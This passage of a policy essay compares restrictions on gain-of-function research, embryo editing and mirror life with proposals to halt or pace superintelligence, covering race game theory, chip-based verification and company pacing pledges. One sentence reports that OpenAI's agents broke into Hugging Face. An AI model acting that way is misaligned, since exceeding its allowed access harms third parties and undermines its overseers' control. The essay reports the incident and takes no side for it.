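The policy states that such research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but the actual prohibition is narrower. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would require a new law, and purely computational research remains legal in most cases.

Microbiologists have criticised the policy for being too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. One of the society's officers said the government should pay for safer laboratories instead. Officials planned to start the policy in mid-November 2026, so it is too early to say which side is right.

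### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an adult's blood cells affects only that patient, but editing an early embryo changes every cell of the resulting child and can affect the child's descendants. The tool CRISPR made both kinds of editing much easier after 2012.

American, British and Chinese science academies held the first summit on human gene editing in December 2015. Its organising committee, chaired by the biologist David Baltimore, encouraged treatments for adults and wanted laboratory research on embryos to continue. In its full statement, reprinted in *On Human Gene Editing* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the committee objected only to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It called this irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. The committee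 did not define that consensus, and the 2025 statement does not define "strong public buy-in" either.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall hearing the news as they arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit on human genome editing, where they had invited him to speak. They let him present his work to about 400 people in the room and more than a million online. Baltimore then condemned the experiment and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

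The researcher had ignored both conditions, and nobody outside his circle had stopped him. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The summit's statement carried no penalties, but it gave other scientists an agreed standard for judging him.

The second summit's organisers still called it irresponsible to create edited babies, but said it was time to define a careful path towards clinical trials. Other scientists thought this sent the wrong signal. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on the practice. They suggested that governments forbid it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, following public notice and debate. The 18 included Berg, who had led the 1974 letter. He and three others in the group had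 also helped to write the 2015 statement, which does not contain the word "moratorium". Governments never adopted a common moratorium, though many already had bans of their own.

At the third summit, in 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts when they wrote their essay, but they were reluctant to credit the summits for that. They claim only that such statements guide scientists, and that summits can issue new ones as the science advances. They also recommend guiding principles for the use of AI in research, but add that stricter governance may be necessary.

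Their caution is justified, because the restraint has other explanations. Editing embryos is still unreliable, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having a clinic screen their embryos. The threat of prison also deters scientists. Baltimore never wanted a permanent ban. In an interview with Caltech after the Hong Kong summit, he predicted pressure to use the technique against illnesses such as Huntington's disease and thought there might one day be a moral duty to do so. Investors have since become interested, and in 2025 at least two American start-ups said they were working towards editing embryos.

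### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth mostly uses only one. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but for years some biologists wanted to. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the early enthusiasm for mirror organisms that would live apart from the rest of nature and could be used in industry without catching infections.

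In December 2024, dozens of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade human immune systems and natural predators, and so spread through many ecosystems. They published a 299-page technical report with the article. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had considered creating a mirror organism a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The group concluded that nobody should create one unless new evidence shows it would be safe.

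Two of those who joined the call explained why in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who seldom ask for bans, but say "every rule has exceptions". Their view carries weight because they were arguing against work that some in their own field had hoped to do.

In February 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed an appeal that repeated the conclusion. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to support work aimed at mirror life, that a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on how to regulate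 the work, held in Japan by scientists who build artificial cells. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international safeguards should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The American policy of July 2026 explicitly includes mirror organisms in its funding ban.

Scientists have not agreed on how early in the work toward a mirror organism restrictions should begin. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body doesn't break them down easily, but some of the same molecules would be needed to build a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* points to a dispute about this in *Nature* in 2025, including a commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. A ban on superintelligence faces the same difficulty with cheaper training methods.

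Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might be impossible once it does. They expect few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to work openly with China on shared rules. They consider secrecy impractical and destabilising, since the materials and skills are available around the world.

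This is very close to MIRI's argument about superintelligence, but scientists have accepted it much more readily for mirror life. One reason is that they lose almost nothing by giving up mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage. The restriction is also untested, because nobody has yet had to give up something they could already make. Estimates of when somebody could make a mirror organism range from about 10 to 30 years from now. Some of the scientists behind the warning told Think Global Health that self-restraint would not be enough by then, and that they want lasting policy.

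### Where AI falls on five measures

The table compares the cases on five features that affect how easily people can keep to a restriction.

| Research | Who could do it | Cost | Commercial value | Visibility of violations | Substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939–40 | A few laboratories | Low at first, huge for a bomb | Possible nuclear power | High for publications, low for secret work | None for a bomb |
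| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few laboratories, soon many | Low | Small then, large within years | Low | Weakened bacteria |
| Altered flu viruses | Specialised laboratories | Moderate | Small | Low without a grant or paper | Safer experiments, for some questions |
| Heritable genome editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | Moderate, perhaps growing | Low until somebody talks | Embryo screening, for most couples |
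| Mirror life | Nobody yet | High | Very small | Low | Mirror molecules, for most uses |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Enormous | High for data centres, low for what happens inside | Existing and specialised models, for some uses |

Restricting frontier AI developers looks fairly easy because there are few of them. A ban that covered research on algorithms would apply to far more people, including the thousands of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Restrictions can also fail when they cover only a few people. In 1939 hardly anyone could do the crucial experiments, but one refusal ruined the plan.

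The expense of developing frontier AI also makes a restriction easier to enforce. He Jiankui needed only a small team and some cooperative medical staff, while a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, because developers then need fewer chips for the same results.

The biggest difference between AI and the other cases is money. The biologists of 1974 gave up seven months of work before there was an industry to object. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later, and the insulin team broke the rules soon after that, with a valuable product in sight. AI companies already have investors, customers and shares on the stock market. They also don't depend on government grants, the main way the United States has restricted biology. Epstein stresses that such funding policies can't bind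 private research without a law behind them, and nearly all frontier AI research is private.

Anyone could see a violation of Szilard's plan, because it meant publishing. In most of the other cases, outsiders had little chance of noticing a violation. The world learned of the edited twins because the researcher wanted recognition, and the American flu review may have missed most of the work it was meant to cover. A large data centre is much harder to hide than a petri dish, but an inspector inside one can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one without the company's records, so enforcement would depend on access to them.

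Several restrictions were easier to accept because substitutes existed. Biologists who had to give up a risky experiment could often answer their question with weakened bacteria, and parents can usually choose an embryo without a genetic disease instead of editing one. Specialised AI could deliver some of the medical benefits that people expect from superintelligence, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted a decisive military lead or a company that had promised investors a machine able to do any job. In 1940 physicists could agree to keep research on the atomic bomb secret, but once they feared that Germany might build one, hardly anyone proposed not building it.

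### Is Asilomar a model for AI?

People who see Asilomar as a model point out that scientists briefly halted promising work on incomplete evidence, before anyone had been hurt and with a clear next step. They then replaced the halt with graded precautions, which regulators relaxed as they learned more, and the field flourished. The Future of Life Institute chose the same conference centre for a 2017 meeting that drew up 23 principles for AI, and its 2023 pause letter began by citing them. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, which call for stronger precautions as models become more capable, on laboratory biosafety levels.

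The comparison also misleads because Asilomar's participants came from a small field, mostly worked at universities, and in many cases knew each other. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because they worked for public institutions, and that this had become harder now that so many worked for companies. The biologists' funders could also make following their agreement a condition of funding. No funder could do the same when the 2023 letter asked AI companies for a pause, and the companies carried on.

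The experiments of 1974 were also much less dangerous than people had feared, so Asilomar's good record doesn't show that its methods would contain a serious danger. Biologists could start with weakened bacteria, watch what happened and tighten or loosen the rules. This approach works as long as an early mistake is survivable. AI developers can do the same with today's models, and the record of the 1970s is a good argument for graded rules on testing and containment, provided someone other than the companies enforces them.

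Asilomar is a poor precedent for a prohibition that lasts until superintelligence is safe, because its participants wanted to resume their work and most could do so within months. The restriction on heritable genome editing is a closer precedent. It has lasted more than a decade under similar conditions, and it survived one flagrant violation because the harm fell on a few children and did not spread. Someone who broke a ban on superintelligence might leave nobody able to punish them. The mirror life campaign is therefore the most similar in purpose, since it aims to prevent even the first success, but so far it has asked companies and governments to give up very little.

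## Whether rival states and companies would keep to a halt

Biologists gave up almost nothing by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. A country that gave up superintelligence might find itself at the mercy of a rival that didn't, and an AI company could lose most of its value. Critics of a ban therefore doubt that anyone would keep to it. Their argument has three steps:

1. If one country or company stops, its rivals will continue.
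2. Whoever stops will fall behind.
3. So stopping changes who reaches superintelligence first, but not whether anyone does.

### The argument from China

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, has argued since the first call for a pause that rivals might not keep to one. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) warned that a one-sided halt could erode democracies' lead over China. It cited the precedent of the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and rapidly developed its own. After the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, AEI's James Pethokoukis pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes AEI's warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation,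 empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the Sanders and Casar bill "a profound mistake" that would make America less competitive. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also oppose negotiated limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write that the United States and China are investing in AI because it can greatly increase a state's power.

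The second step of the argument is sound. By MIRI's estimate, America's lead over China would last only about six months. The first step is less certain. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. Brookings also describes China as pursuing a different approach to AI, though some Chinese companies do talk about matching human intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American belief in a race to a few ideas that became popular with officials after ChatGPT came out, including the idea that the winner would dominate permanently. But even if China started with different aims, it could still decide to take the lead if America gave it up.

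Even if the first two steps are right, the third doesn't quite follow. If the leader stops, superintelligence arrives later, because the follower has to do the remaining research without a leader to learn from. The delay might be short, but safety researchers could use it. The argument is also about a country that stops alone, while the 2025 statement could equally mean a ban that binds everyone. The Soviet example is more troubling for supporters of a halt, because the Soviet Union had signed that treaty. But the treaty provided for no inspections, so the example is mainly evidence against a ban that nobody can check.

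### "If I don't, someone else will"

People use the prediction that rivals will carry on to excuse their own work, but the prediction may not excuse that work even if it is right. Anthropic's defence of building frontier models also depends on this prediction. In the version Lawfare quotes, the defence applies "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do it with more enthusiasm. Taking the job looks right if it is judged only by its results. Williams thought this judgment overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't responsible for his replacement's. Most people agree in extreme cases, and wouldn't excuse a hired killer on the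 grounds that his client would otherwise have hired someone else.

Someone who cares only about results still has to show that a replacement would do the same work just as soon and less carefully. A junior engineer might be able to show this, but a leading AI company can't easily do so because there are so few of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that when Anthropic is ahead it "also accelerates the field", but argues that it also raises other companies' standards, since they copy practices that help Anthropic recruit. There is some evidence for this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. It is impossible at present to measure whether better standards make up for the extra speed.

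A developer who builds superintelligence only because others would do it anyway ought to welcome a rule that stops every company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely and will bring great benefits. Those reasons would apply even if China stopped too, so competition can't be his only reason for continuing.

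### A game between two countries

Roussel and colleagues test the race objection with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They imagine two countries that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Each country cares only about itself and can win safely, lose safely to its rival, or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused.

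Four quantities determine what a country should do:

- The **capability gap**, written Δ (delta), is how far one country is ahead.
- The **winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The **cost of lost control**, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C.
- The **technological uncertainty**, σ (sigma), is how unsure both countries are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, being ahead or moving faster matters less.

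A country's expected payoff is

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where p is its chance of winning, s is the chance that its own system would be safe, and s′ is the same for its rival. Both s and s′ are 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the countries are equal, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the formulas in the paper's appendix give it an 82% chance and the other 18%.

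If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.1226C, so the country should pause when C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is worth about 0.182 − 0.1226C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so the country should pause only when C is above about 8.9.

| Cost of lost control (C) | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival races | Race, rival races | Best choice |
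| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than a safe defeat. At C = 1, the value of a safe defeat is halfway between those of victory and catastrophe. Both countries then race and get 0.28 each, though each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and it is what AEI has in mind. Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which both countries race "Preemption".

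At C = 5, a country wants to pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and to race if it doesn't. The paper calls this "Trust". At C = 10, both countries pause even without trust, which the paper calls "Safe Harmony".

The fourth outcome, "Subversion", arises when one country is well ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2), with everything else as before, it should pause once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival is racing. The laggard has a worse chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by racing and continues until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.6 both pause, whereas equal countries might still race at that level. On these numbers, the country behind, currently China, most needs persuading.

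Smaller prizes make a halt easier. If the prize W falls to 0.7 in the equal case, the two thresholds drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes a halt easier, because racing then improves a country's chances less. Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

The calculation shows that racing isn't always in a country's interest, but it can't show that any government now sees the risk that way. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving in the right direction, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before the current US administration. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

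Several assumptions also make a halt look easier than it would be. The paper acknowledges that more countries would probably make a stable pause less likely, and that leaders who face elections may put short-term interests ahead of their country's. It also assumes that both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. If one of two equal countries put C at 10 and the other put it at 1, the first would pause, the second would race, and the second would usually win. The most generous assumption is that pausing removes the danger completely. In the model, when both countries pause, one still wins and its superintelligence is certain to be safe, whereas a real moratorium could end with nobody any closer to a safe superintelligence.

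### Counting chips

The outcome in the middle row of the table depends on whether each country can tell what the other is doing. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that Washington would be unlikely to accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, and that Beijing would be unlikely to stop while American companies were ahead.

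Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 12,000 H100 chips three months at the optimistic speed used for MIRI's limits. The chips alone would cost nearly $400 million, and the site would draw as much electricity as more than 10,000 American homes. Only a few factories can make chips like these, so inspectors could start from sales records.

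*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how inspection might work. Governments would first look for existing chips, using companies' reports, supply records, intelligence, unusual electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand to see a suspicious site at short notice. They would then track new chips from the factory to the monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the visits. American and Chinese agencies would each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other or a neutral body.

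Inspectors inside a data center would have to tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. That distinction is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing time is spent on the model attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. An inspector would need to see the software, or at least check whether the model's weights were changing. Companies and armies would both hesitate to give a rival that much access.

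Smaller runs are easier to hide. At the same speed, about 120 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in three months. They would cost about $4 million and use no more electricity than a supermarket. A government that wanted to cheat could easily leave that many chips out of its records. One such run might do little harm at first, but runs of that size would matter more every year as algorithms improved.

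Research is the hardest part to check. A few people can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a handful of chips, well below the number that the treaty would register, without a special building or unusual supplies. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. This might work in a company with thousands of employees, some of whom would object, but a secret government team chosen for its loyalty would be much less likely to be exposed. Interviews can also show who has stopped publishing. A Soviet physicist noticed in 1942 that scientists had stopped publishing on fission, but a scientist may stop for many reasons.

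A halt could be checked fairly well at first and less well later. It would also need enforcement against countries outside it. Scher and colleagues expect that if only America and China stopped, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. They propose export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting a forbidden project. That might mean a cyberattack if the project were in a small country, but disrupting a nuclear power's project could start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

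### Slowing down instead

Rivals would give up less by pacing AI development than by halting it, so more of them might agree to pacing. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

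Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. He supported it and would have gone further. The modest request can appeal even to people who think the race with China rules out slowing today, since they may still want the option later.

The companies face a dilemma similar to the countries'. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman said "we may have to pace" AI development so that society could prepare. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to adopt a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. Competition law may be an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back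 their products. So far the companies have slowed only separately and briefly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training to investigate incidents, but were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) takes up the employees' phrase. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before the critical stage could greatly reduce the risk. He wants evaluators inside every company first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to include China.

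On 30 November Amodei outlined an accompanying law. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally using an advanced model, and governments could block models they judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

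In the meantime, Anthropic will voluntarily keep each new model from working on capabilities for 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly little. He had earlier compared the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop, and he now thinks 85 would be more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei says he wants. The real delay from the 14-day waits would be shorter than 12 weeks, because researchers and older models can keep working on capabilities.

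Casar objects that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have secrets to protect. If companies limit what evaluators see even in inspections the companies volunteered for, inspectors from a rival country can expect to see much less.

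The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a much longer delay. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, describes a joint regulatory regime as the plan's central part. Under this regime, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and under inspection. They would publish everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*.

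Semafor reported that people who want faster AI dismissed the fear behind the plan. Kokotajlo replied that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and he expects even the slower path to transform the economy, with output possibly doubling every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A bigger difficulty is that the deal would have to survive at least three US presidential elections before 2040, and any winner could withdraw. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that their audience probably won't listen, but they still think it is worth recommending what would be good.

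Pacing requires each side to give up less than a ban does, so each has less reason to cheat. But it is harder to police. Any huge new training run would violate a ban, whereas pacing allows many large runs, so an inspector must judge whether one has made too much progress. Pacing also leaves all the chips and staff in place, so a country that left the agreement could be racing again within weeks. Roussel and colleagues suspect that if they added a third option, in which a country takes more care but keeps developing, it would be the rational choice only under very specific conditions.

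### What governments have said

The subject came up at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives the Future of Life Institute's account of the week. On the Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing. None of them called for a prohibition. Aguirre welcomed these calls but wanted every country to halt the most dangerous work, particularly self-improving AI, and to shut companies out of its market if they failed to meet basic safety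 rules. Countries without leading AI companies have few other ways to put pressure on those that have them.

A week later, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which commits the companies to outside audits and board oversight but doesn't limit what they may build. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump said at the event, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. In the game's terms, that is a winner's advantage close to 1. He also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which would make it confusing to ban one and not the other.

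Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile or wary. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted by Alberto. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants tight controls on selling advanced chips to China and says a slowdown must not let China overtake America, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing can see this as an offer to stay in second place. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai gave more attention to Anthropic's technical argument that people will have less say over AI once models develop their own successors. Neither text is a statement of government policy.

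The two governments have agreed on one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced work on it in September, when Trump hosted a state visit from China. Each government could use the hotline to warn the other about an accident, but not to check the other's data centres.
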